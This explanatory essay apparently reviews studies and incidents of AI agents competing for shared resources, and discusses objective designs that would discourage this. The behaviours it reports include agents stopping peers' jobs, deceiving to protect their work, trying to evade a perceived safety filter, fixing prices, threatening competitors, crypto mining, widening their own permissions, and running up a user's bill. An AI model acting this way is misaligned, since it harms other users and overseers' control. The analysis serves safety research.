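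Two of the four conditions for displacement were in place from the start, because each agent's instruction left out the other users' wishes, and because harmful actions were available. The agents still had to think of those actions and choose them over stopping to ask a person. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that anyone prompted them to do so, and in that sense the sabotage was spontaneous. The sabotage is good evidence that current models can find such a plan and will sometimes carry it out.

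The experiment is very poor evidence of how often agents clash in ordinary work. The commentary calls it closer to a stress test and notes that conflicting tasks and wide privileges rarely coincide in normal use. They do sometimes coincide, though. Anthropic based the design on behaviour it had seen in real deployments, and its own Mythos 5 agents had clashed in a similar way when a faulty set-up put them in one workspace. The experiment also included only Claude models, and every agent faced copies of itself, so an agent that responds to interference by escalating would always meet opponents that do the same.

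### A queue with too little room

Anthropic's job-queue experiment is a better test of scarcity. Agents had to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

To see why an agent might do this, suppose ten agents each send one request a second, and the system hands out places in proportion to requests. Each agent gets 10% of the places. If one agent starts sending 30 requests a second, it makes 30 of the 39 requests and gets 77% of the places. Once all ten do the same, each is back to 10% and the system has to handle 30 times the original traffic. As with the drivers in Pigou's example, no agent is better off than before, and none has a reason to slow down first.

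Anthropic gives figures for only one run and does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had not flooded it with requests. If the capacity was 120 jobs, the agents wasted many requests but users would have lost almost nothing, whereas if it was 1,200, the agents ruined the service for all users, including themselves.

No agent in this experiment had an allowance, and Anthropic does not report that any agent stopped another's job. Their behaviour therefore counts as contention rather than displacement under the definitions used for the 16-core cluster.

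Anthropic attributes the flood partly to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model in similar circumstances tend to make the same choice, even from a huge range of options. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 picked the same name for their branch of the code. If one agent decides to flood a queue, its copies probably will too.

An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) distinguishes agents' tendency to make the same choice from greed. Agents in groups of nine shared limited capacity and saw the same record of earlier results. A group could complete up to eight jobs, but only if its members did not all make the same choice. The researchers gave each group no number, one number shared by all its members, or a different number for each member.

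| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

Nine of the 24 Sol groups completed all eight jobs when the agents in a group had different numbers, and none did when they shared one. The most popular option remained about as popular overall, receiving 158 of 216 requests with different numbers and 160 with a shared number, but the choices were distributed differently within each group. Another model, Haiku, did not benefit from different numbers because its agents chose the popular option every time.

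Identical agents can crowd a resource simply because they reason the same way. Companies often run many copies of one model, so this crowding could be common.

### One agent per user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is the most detailed study of agents under scarcity. The researchers compared teams, in which each user had their own agent, with a coordinator, a single agent that served every user. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, normally 20 times each per arrangement. Each user had their own goal, and there was never enough for everyone to get all they wanted, but compromises were possible.

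In the first setting, between four and sixteen researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the chunks of text that language models process and that providers charge for. In one scenario, four users had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. Users showed how important their jobs were only by mentioning deadlines and consequences. Paliskara and colleagues scored each episode by dividing the total value of the completed jobs by the highest total value possible within the budget.

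In the second setting, four users each needed a fix tested and merged into shared code before a deadline, with only one or two machines to run the tests. The third was a fully booked clinic, where urgent patients needed same-day appointments. An episode counted as a success for a patient only if that patient got an appointment in time and whoever lost their slot got a new one. The table compares the coordinator with teams whose agents could message one another.

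| Setting | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget (share of best value) | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code merging (share of best value) | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic (patients handled successfully) | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

The fourth setting involved group food orders and travel bookings in which one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams whose agents could not communicate did far worse with the token budget, reaching 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

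The token budget also led to the behaviour closest to displacement in any of these experiments. Every agent had tools that could stop or shrink running jobs, including other users' jobs. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max stopped or shrank a peer's job without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Agents built on Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times on average, and those built on Opus 5 never did.

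Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, so agents may often have been stopping trivial jobs to make room for important ones. The counts combine cases where an agent freed tokens for another user's urgent job with the quite different cases where it freed them for its own. The agents also had no individual shares of the budget, so none was over its allowance. Paliskara and colleagues used Sonnet 5 to judge whether a peer had consented and did not check its judgments against people's.

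Even so, the average ranged from zero to seven across models that faced the same scarcity, tools and user requests. Scarcity and opportunity were evidently not enough to produce displacement, and something about each model's training made a large difference. This fits Thorstad's distinction between resources being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing them.

A more common problem was that agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents took some action during the episode, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams had different scenarios, which may explain part of the drop. But an agent with a strong tendency to acquire resources would be unlikely to stay idle overnight while its user's jobs waited and other agents spent the budget.

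Paliskara and colleagues suspect that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. When they added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value, the Claude teams did better than the coordinator in scenarios with four and eight users. In the code-merging setting, teams merged the more valuable of two fixes first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinator.

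The clinic is an unusual case because the job required displacing people. The calendar was full, so an agent could help an urgent patient only by moving someone else's routine appointment. Opus 5's agents were too reluctant to do this. When patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, 75% of those the agents failed to fit in got an appointment on a later day because the agent left the routine bookings alone. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to insist on same-day visits, act on information from other callers and book before the call ended. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. A few sentences of instruction made the agents much more willing to take a slot from someone else, in this case for good reasons.

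In the group bookings, agents often harmed other users without knowing it. In 65% to 77% of episodes, at least one agent overrode the special request, for example by removing an item that its owner wanted. Someone had sent the request to the agent that finalised the booking in 94% to 99% of completed episodes, but it reached that agent's working text before the agent committed in only 47% to 67%. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes and blocked the final step until the agent had read its messages. Agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. Better information would prevent many of these harms, but not those caused by an agent that knew what another user wanted and gave it no weight.

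No one threatened these agents or ordered them to beat the others, and their tasks resembled ordinary office work, so the study is much better evidence of spontaneous behaviour than the clash over programming languages. However, it cannot show how often agents would behave this way in real offices, because language models helped to write every scenario, the researchers chose the budgets so that users would compete, and people who share a real cluster usually have quotas and colleagues to complain to.

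### Competing vending machines

In a market, an agent can also gain at others' expense by acquiring leverage over competitors. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, has a test called *Vending-Bench 2* in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Its score is the money in its account at the end. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Each agent is instructed to "maximize your profits relative to theirs" and told that only the most profitable will continue to operate after a year, while the others will be shut down.

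Andon Labs ran an early version of Mythos Preview in the Arena against Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reported in the model's April 2026 system card (a published account of its abilities and risks) that the model made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies, then threatened to cut them off to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that a supplier had not billed. Neither of the other models did anything like this. Andon Labs did not test the final version, which Anthropic expected to behave at least modestly better.

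In June, Andon Labs tested Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic sells to the public with extra safeguards. The safeguards never intervened during the test, so according to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the results describe the underlying model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model also planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer and control its supply. It falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price.

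Fable 5 also tried to fix prices with its rivals. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 proposed every price agreement that was made. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude, but its rate of collusion per email was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

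Five runs is a very small sample. Andon Labs also reported results from other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small samples).

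Agents can collude without the Arena's instructions. Anthropic ran a simpler pricing game in which three to eight Claude agents sold the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They also matched one another's prices to the penny when they had no direct way to communicate, by watching the public listings. This collusion harms customers, but the sellers take nothing from each other.

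The Arena's objective gives agents more reason to harm each other than a service-level objective does. An agent with a response-time target gains nothing from its neighbour's losses in themselves. If an agent is maximising its profits relative to a competitor's, a dollar lost by the competitor helps it as much as a dollar it earns. The threat of shutdown adds a further incentive. The results therefore show that some models look for leverage when their instructions reward it, but they don't show that they would do so under a neutral target.

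As with the token budget, models in the same situation behaved quite differently, so the instructions alone do not explain the behaviour. Opus 4.8 worked under the same instructions and had largely stopped using the tactics that Andon Labs had seen in earlier models. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of these three newer models colluded, although all of them deceived suppliers.

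It is unclear whether such behaviour helps an agent make more money. Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals in the Arena. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench while it invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and won three of its four Arena games with an average balance of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. These few games do not show how a model would have done if it had been honest.

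A bigger difficulty is that the models can tell they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. It also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later proposed it under a more respectable name. It would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided what was easy to detect rather than what was most harmful, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. A model might well be more careful with real money and customers. But if it behaves well only when it believes the stakes are real, it could misbehave when it mistakes a real situation for a simulation.

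Training might explain the preference for leverage if it had rewarded something similar. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company screened Mythos Preview's training tasks for any in which acquiring resources or gaining influence would help the model earn a high reward. No task scored highly, and staff who reviewed the highest-scoring tasks found nothing worrying. This makes direct reward for resource acquisition a less likely explanation. But Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in theory learn to seek power from tasks that reward only long-term planning or permitted ways of gaining influence. Screening tasks one at a time might not catch that.

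### Destructive actions during coding tasks

An agent can also damage shared systems when it has no rival. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for this with transcripts of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. In each session, a Claude model had done something destructive without adequate permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database. The researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive step and let different models continue for up to eight actions. Another language model simulated most of the computer's responses, and Opus 4.7 rated the models' actions on scales from 0 to 10.

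Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to act destructively, and more likely than Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to affect more people, for instance by changing a shared database instead of local code. It bypassed safeguards and went beyond the user's request more often than Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes this as overeagerness and calls it rare in absolute terms, with 1–2% of sessions flagged.

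Anthropic does not specify whether that percentage refers to ordinary sessions or to the continuations in the test. If it refers to ordinary sessions, a company that ran 10,000 a day could expect 100 to 200 of them to be flagged. Anthropic compares the models by their average ratings and does not give a separate rate for each.

These results depend heavily on where a test begins. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview in invented scenarios where the agent was halfway through a task that was hard to finish without side effects, was short of time and could not reach a human. It acted destructively in 0.3% of cases, fewer than any earlier model. Anthropic then ran an earlier version of the transcript test, which started from points where a model had already gone wrong once. The rates were far higher but still below 50%, so the models usually did not repeat the mistake.

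Starting from known failures is an efficient way to compare models, but it does not measure how often a model gets into such a position by itself. Anthropic found that models are more likely to act destructively when they continue their own past transcripts than when they continue another model's, so it drew transcripts from several models and averaged the results.

According to the system card, measurements inside the network indicated that, in some cases of reckless or destructive action, Mythos 5 represented its actions as transgressions while it was taking them. Ignorance therefore does not explain those cases, though it does explain many of the overridden group bookings.

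Most of these actions do not acquire resources. An agent that deletes a file or skips a safety check gains no machines, so the flagged sessions do not show how often displacement occurs. One action counted in the Mythos Preview tests, stopping jobs without explicit permission, could free up capacity. Anthropic lists it alongside deleted files and overwritten code and gives no separate figure.

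## Cases reported from training and everyday use

A few conflicts over resources have emerged during training runs and ordinary work, where nobody was testing for them. These cases arose more naturally than those in the experiments, but the published accounts are short and usually come from only one of the parties involved. The best documented case involves Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5.

### Mathematics agents that stopped one another

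In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that agents fought one another when they were supposed to be solving mathematics problems. The company's automated monitoring, which scans most internal use of its models, including tests, found the behaviour. Faulty launch software sometimes started several agents in the same working directory, with shared files, utilities and request limits. Many agents stopped the ones they shared resources with and tried to keep others from stopping them. Some set up programs to keep stopping duplicates, and some used deception to protect their own work.

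Anthropic says that such "turf wars" are very rare and that it had observed only this one. The agents' tasks did not conflict, unlike those in Anthropic's later experiment with three programming languages. If the launch software had worked properly, every agent could have worked on its own problem undisturbed.

The case is close to displacement, although any work the agents lost was Anthropic's own. Anthropic does not describe any division of the request limits among the agents, so it is unclear whether any agent exceeded an allowance. But the agents were never meant to share a workspace, and solving a mathematics problem does not normally involve stopping someone else's work.

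One possible explanation is competition for resources. If ten agents share a limit of 50 requests a minute equally, each gets five, and an agent that stops five of the others doubles its share to ten. An agent that needed more requests would have had a reason to stop others. However, Anthropic does not report that the agents were reaching their limits or that any of them gave this reason.

The agents may instead have been tidying up. An agent that finds two copies of a calculation running could easily assume that one is left over from its own earlier attempt. Stopping the extra copy is routine and prevents two programs from writing to the same file. Anthropic's account gives this some support, because some agents set up programs that targeted "duplicate" processes. If this explanation is right, the agents were mistaken about who owned the work, and any extra capacity they gained was incidental.

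Self-defence could better explain the deception and why the fight continued. An agent cannot finish a problem if something keeps stopping it, so it has a reason to protect itself whatever the problem is. Bostrom includes self-preservation among his convergent values for similar reasons. Self-defence does not explain how the fight began, since the first agent to stop another had nothing to defend itself against.

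All three explanations could be true at once. Perhaps one agent removed what looked like a leftover process, the process's owner took precautions, and everyone else mistook those precautions for hostile software. This could happen without any competition, although a tight request limit would have made the conflict worse.

Some agents also wrongly assumed that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and shutting them down, and they tried to avoid triggering it. This is worrying whatever started the conflict, because these agents tried to get around what they believed was a safety control. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term, strategic evasion of oversight, and these attempts appear to have been improvised.

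The same system card, in its corrected version of 25 June, puts the model's alignment risk at "very low". In August, Anthropic raised its overall estimate for high-stakes misalignment one step to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's risk report cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. The higher estimate therefore doesn't show that turf wars had become more common.

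### Gaining access to finish a task

Resources include access as well as machines, and the monitoring found more cases involving access. Mythos 5 got round a restriction to achieve some version of what a user had asked for in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked.

In one test, the model had to edit files it lacked permission to change, so it arranged for the system to grant it that permission later. Before doing this, it considered whether a human reviewer would find it "appropriate or alarming" and concluded that a reasonable operator would prefer a safe, open workaround to a failed task. It also told the user what it had done.

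The motive is much clearer here than in the fight between the mathematics agents. The model sought access because it could not complete the task without it, and its stated plan was to keep the change narrow. It disclosed the workaround, but it assumed what the operator would have wanted instead of asking.

In another case, a human told two agents, one supervising the other, not to edit a job that was already running. Both acknowledged the instruction, but the supervised agent then treated a message from its supervisor as permission to edit the job. An agent that misreads a message this way could also conclude that it may stop a neighbour's program, even if its instructions forbade it.

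### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

ROME is a programming agent developed by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It has 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and uses about 3 billion of them at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. Its developers describe an unexpected problem in their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025).

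Early one morning, a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The alerts included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform many calculations to earn digital coins. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team then compared the alert times with its own records and found that the traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs showed that it had started the steps that led to the traffic.

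The developers also report that the agent opened a connection through which an outside computer could have gained remote access, and that it diverted graphics processors from training to mining. They call these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools freely under reinforcement learning. Their claims do not all have the same support:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The training servers sent traffic that resembled mining | Firewall alerts |
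| The traffic was connected with the agent's activity | Matching times in separate records |
| The agent started the steps that led to the traffic | The agent's logs |
| Processors were mining instead of training | The developers' statement, with no amounts |
| Reinforcement learning produced the behaviour as an instrumental side effect | The developers' interpretation |

The phrase "instrumental side effect" is also ambiguous, because a side effect may not serve any goal. The developers write that the behaviour was neither requested in the tasks nor required for them, and they do not identify a goal it served.

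### Could mining have raised ROME's reward?

During training, ROME received a positive reward only when its attempt passed all of a task's unit tests, which are automatic checks that a program works. The developers added the test files only after the agent had finished, so it could not read them while it worked. They also removed unreliable tasks, such as those that depended on outside services with request limits.

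Digital coins seem unlikely to help an agent pass such tests, because they do not correct a program and mining them uses processing power that the agent might need. An agent could in theory spend the money on more computing power or outside help, but the developers do not report that ROME bought anything. Going by their description, the expected gain from mining was about zero, so the fourth condition for the argument about measured targets was not met.

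Reinforcement learning can still strengthen a useless action by chance. The developers based their training method on the REINFORCE algorithm, which in its basic form makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including steps that contributed nothing. Suppose half of all attempts pass, whether or not the agent mines. Successful attempts with mining make mining more likely, and successful attempts without it make mining less likely. On average the two effects cancel, but over a limited number of attempts one may outweigh the other. If mining slowed the agent enough to make it fail more often, training would tend to discourage it.

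The developers' final method splits an attempt into stretches, each usually ending with a tool call, and credits them separately, giving less weight to those further from the outcome. This should reduce how often training accidentally reinforces irrelevant steps, though it cannot prevent it entirely.

The agent might also have learned about mining before reinforcement learning began, since language models learn from text and code. In that case, reinforcement learning may only have given it more opportunities to run code. Comparing how often the agent mined at the beginning and end of training would help distinguish these possibilities, but the developers do not report those rates.

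### Doubts about the ROME case

The technical report doesn't show the agent reasoning that money would help it complete its task, but public discussion soon attributed a motive to it. *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, claims that the model did reason this way, though several commenters objected that the post's author had read a motive into the evidence. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case with convergent instrumental goals.

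One commenter questioned whether ROME was the model responsible. The developers mention reinforcement learning, but they describe the incident in a section on preparing training data and say it happened while they were generating examples of agents at work. They used other, stronger models to produce many of those examples. If one of those models did the mining, ROME's reward cannot explain it.

Another possibility, suggested by a commenter in a separate discussion, *sfv's shortform*, is that the agent unknowingly installed a malicious software package. The commenter pointed out that a remote connection would be of little use to an agent already running inside Alibaba's cloud, but very useful to an outside attacker. The logs do not rule this out. An agent that installs such a package still starts the steps that lead to the mining, even if it isn't seeking cryptocurrency.

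A follow-up attributed to Alibaba, which another commenter quoted on LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation. According to the quotation, a model was investigating unusually high processor use on a server as part of a security audit and "decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner" to create a suspicious process for the scenario. If so, the mining was a misguided attempt to do the task. This could also explain why the alerts returned, because training often repeats the same task many times. It is less clear why such a simulation would need a connection to an outside computer.

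The case also appears in the OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry does not independently confirm the case. Its summary is AI-generated, and its explanation of why the case qualifies as an incident refers to an unrelated lawsuit about a chatbot.

There is reasonable evidence that an agent's activity caused the suspicious traffic, but very little that the agent wanted money. The developers did not publish the wording of the task, the agent's reasoning just before the mining, or the account that was due to receive the coins, all of which would help to settle the question. An account belonging to a known criminal group, for example, would point strongly to malicious software. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the developers responded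 by tightening the model's restrictions.

### Two reports from Codex users

In June 2026, Tanishq Mathew Abraham posted that an agent running on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had cancelled two other agents' runs on shared processors. If the agent did this to make room for its own work, it would be a simple case of displacement, and would resemble the shared-server example more closely than the cases of the mathematics agents and ROME do.

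This is a single anecdote, however. Programmers often cancel runs that have frozen or that a newer version has replaced, and an agent might do the same. Classifying the case would require knowing whether the agent used the processors afterwards, what it knew about the other runs, and whether its instructions gave it any authority over them.

In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, another user describes an agent that acquired resources without displacing anyone. According to the post, several Codex sessions had instructions to keep working until each had finished its batch. The instructions prohibited using ChatGPT's website, among other things, but did not mention OpenAI's pay-per-use service. When one session reached the user's subscription limit, it wrote a program that continued the work through that service and ran up a bill of $453 in a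 day.

This case fits the argument about measured targets well. The agent's goal was to finish the batch, with no mention of expense. The agent found a way to spend the user's money, and nothing in its instructions discouraged this. The user had never thought to prohibit the paid service, partly because Claude Code, another company's programming agent, had always asked before spending money.

Both reports come from individual users, and neither is good evidence of how Codex usually behaves. The user could check the bill, but it is harder to establish why an agent cancelled a run, especially if the only evidence is the agent's own explanation.

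### Anthropic's audit of training tasks

Such cases would be less surprising if training had rewarded agents for gaining resources. Anthropic audited Mythos Preview's training tasks and found none that strongly encouraged power-seeking, but the audit's value depends on how the company carried it out.

An early version of Mythos Preview scored the tasks, using information from Anthropic about how each one worked. It had to look for incentives to gain power or resources, and for goals that extended broadly into the real world. The scorer also had to consider whether a strategy learned in a simulation would be worrying if the model used it elsewhere.

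No task scored above 18 out of 100, and Anthropic's staff reviewed every one that scored above 5. The scorer repeatedly failed to produce a result for 0.3% of tasks, so staff checked those by hand.

The scorer was an early version of the same model, so it could have shared the model's blind spots. One way to test the scorer would be to add tasks that clearly reward resource acquisition and count how many it catches. Anthropic's description of the audit does not mention such a test.

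The scores also depend on how the scorer applied its instructions, which were to look for tasks in which accumulating resources, information or capabilities could improve performance. Taken literally, that would include many programming tasks, since extra memory or time often helps. The low scores suggest that the scorer applied a stricter standard, perhaps because the tasks gave the model no way to obtain more resources. Anthropic acknowledges that it knows of no satisfactory precise definition of a narrow task, and presents the scores as an attempt to quantify the idea.

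An audit of tasks can also miss incentives that come from the surrounding system. Agents working on mathematics problems fought after a launch fault gave them shared files and request limits, although an audit would probably give such problems a very low score because solving them requires no influence over anything. To anticipate the fighting, an auditor would have to examine how the company runs its agents as well as what it asks them to do.

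Anthropic also reviewed Mythos 5's behaviour during training. Other Claude models summarised several hundred thousand transcripts and rated how surprising or worrying each was, and researchers read many of the summaries. The model sometimes exploited leaked answers, guessed what a hidden test would check, or repeated a failed action many times. But the reviewers found no clear case of a deceptive or very surprising action that was not at least roughly aimed at solving the task, and no sign of unexpected, coherent goals. This is moderately good evidence against a general desire for resources, but weaker evidence about whether agents take resources to finish a task, because such behaviour would count as aimed at the task.

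### How often such cases occur

None of these reports gives a rate of displacement. Anthropic calls turf wars very rare, but this could mean that agents seldom fight when they share a workspace, or that they seldom share one by accident. Suppose a company launches 100,000 groups of agents, a fault puts two of the groups into shared workspaces, and one of those two groups fights. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000, but the rate among groups that shared a workspace is 1 in 2. A company planning to run many agents on the same machines would need the second figure.

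Even with the right total, one case is too few for a useful estimate. If such events occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the average number of events over the same amount of use is 0.03 to 5.6.

Anthropic's figure of less than 0.01% for circumventing restrictions is a percentage of individual responses, and an agent may produce hundreds of responses during a long task. If each task takes 200 responses and no task includes more than one violation, a rate of 0.01% per response would mean violations in 2% of tasks.

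ROME's developers say they analysed their logs statistically, but they published categories of unsafe behaviour rather than counts. Users' anecdotes are even less informative about how often such behaviour occurs, because people are more likely to post about an agent that cancels someone's work than about one that waits its turn.

Published cases also depend on what companies choose to disclose. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with publishing a lot of information it did not have to, some of it alarming. A company that monitors its agents closely and reports what it finds may therefore appear to have more problems than one that does neither.

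### Recklessness and the problem of motive

The best published analysis of motive concerns a different kind of case. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found recklessness, which it describes as a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task", and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks.

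In one incident, the model looked for money to pay for something it needed to register an account that would help with its task. The money was clearly instrumental. An agent like this would have no use for money once its task was complete, but it could still do serious harm before then. In Thorstad's terms, it would pursue resources, but not to a catastrophic degree.

Anthropic at first relied heavily on the models' own reasoning, which repeatedly described the outside systems as simulated. It later concluded that it should not have used this reasoning to make such strong claims about what the models believed. To investigate further, its researchers resumed transcripts from particular points after changing the evidence the model saw. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the systems were real, it became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, stopping only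 when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation was therefore a poor explanation of its behaviour.

The mathematics agents, which appear to have been trying to finish their problems, may also have been reckless, but Anthropic's September assessment did not cover them. The same method could help explain why they fought. Researchers could restart the agents from just before one first stopped another, with a much higher request limit. If they fought as often as before, competition for requests would be an unlikely cause. In other reruns, researchers could label every process with its owner's name. If most of the fighting then stopped, the agents had probably been removing what they took to be their own duplicates.

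## Changing the objective and the infrastructure

An agent has a reason to displace a neighbour only if its target omits or underweights the neighbour's losses, it can take the neighbour's resources, it can discover how to do so, and the gain exceeds the penalty. Designers can change the objective so that it fully counts the neighbour's losses or raises the penalty above the gain, and administrators can change the infrastructure so that the agent cannot take the resources. Preventing the agent from discovering how to take them is harder, because an agent that is bad at finding harmful plans will usually be bad at finding useful ones too.

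### The price of displacement

Suppose an agent scores 1 for meeting its target and 0 for missing it. It loses w points for removing a neighbour and c points for buying capacity. If both methods are certain to work, removal scores 1 − w, buying scores 1 − c, and doing nothing scores 0. Buying scores highest when c is less than both w and 1. If the designers left w out of the objective, removal scores 1 and beats buying even when c is close to 0.

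The necessary size of w depends on the alternatives. If c is 0.2, any w above 0.2 is enough. If buying costs the same but works only nine times in ten, its expected score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so w has to exceed 0.3. If no capacity is for sale, w has to exceed 1. A value of w that protected the neighbour for months could therefore fail on the day the supplier runs out. Administrators can also lower c, for example by approving reasonable requests for capacity within minutes.

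### Including other users' targets

Designers can remove the first condition by adding the neighbour's results to the agent's objective. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2021) adds other agents' expected rewards, each multiplied by a weight called a caring coefficient, to the agent's own. In one of its simulations, two agents each had to make a box in a factory with only one key. With a weight of 0, the first agent left with the key and finished on −24 points, while the second could not make its box and finished on −123. Returning the key would have lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so any weight above 1/90 made the first agent return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent also let the second go first, which lowered its own score by another 8 points and raised the second's by 8.

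A small weight on others' results can prevent a large harm that brings the agent little benefit, but it may still allow smaller harms. Suppose the agent on the shared server scores 1 point for each of its own requests answered within 300 milliseconds and 0.08 for each of the neighbour's. In the M/M/1 model, removing the neighbour completely would give the agent's service about 3.6 more timely answers a second and the neighbour's about 47 fewer, so the agent would score higher by leaving the neighbour alone. But it would score higher still by blocking about 9 of the neighbour's 52 requests a second.

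Giving too much weight to one user's reward can hurt others. In another simulation by Alamdari and colleagues, an agent's shortest route ran through a garden whose owner lost 20 points whenever anybody crossed it. The agent walked around the garden when the owner's reward had a weight of 1, but when the weight was 10, it spent 50 points on a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer route as well.

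The method also requires knowing what other users want and measuring it on a common scale. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they solved neither problem. Both are easier in a data centre where every team has a service-level objective, as in Rosu and Dan's planner, which converts each service's failures into dollars. But a nightly backup may have no such objective, and the agent might also have to anticipate needs nobody has expressed yet. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) gives the example of a robot chef in a shared student kitchen that should not finish the milk if others might need some later.

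### Limits on expected harm

A penalty also fails if the reward for meeting the target rises far enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that an agent with a penalty of 100 points for a collision may still collide if it expects to gain more elsewhere. In the small case above, suppose w is 3 and the agent cannot buy capacity. The agent leaves its neighbour alone when meeting the target is worth 1 point. If the company makes the target worth 10 points during a sale, removal scores 7 and becomes the best choice.

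A constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in 1999, keeps harm separate from reward. The agent solves this problem:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the agent's policy, J_r(π) is its expected total reward, J_c(π) is its expected total harm, and d is the limit on that harm. Both totals give less weight to later events. If d is zero and the measure of harm includes removing a neighbour, the constraint forbids removing one, however valuable the target becomes. The constraint overrides the fourth condition because no gain can compensate for exceeding the limit.

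In practice, software often solves the problem by turning the limit back into a penalty. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual expression, J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), where the multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of harm. Training adjusts the policy to maximise this expression and λ to minimise it. When expected harm J_c(π) is above the limit d, raising λ lowers the expression, so λ rises until the policy changes. Designers therefore choose an acceptable amount of harm and training sets λ, though the policy may break the limit while λ is still adjusting.

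An agent has no reason to stay below a limit greater than zero. It can use the whole allowance if doing so raises its reward, just as a product team can use its whole error budget.

A limit on the average also allows rare disasters. Suppose the agent may cause at most 200 lost requests an hour on average. A plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all 187,200 of the neighbour's hourly requests loses about 187 on average, which is within the limit. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that designers can replace the average with a measure such as conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. Over the worst 1% of hours, the same plan loses an average of 18,720 requests, which would exceed a limit of 200.

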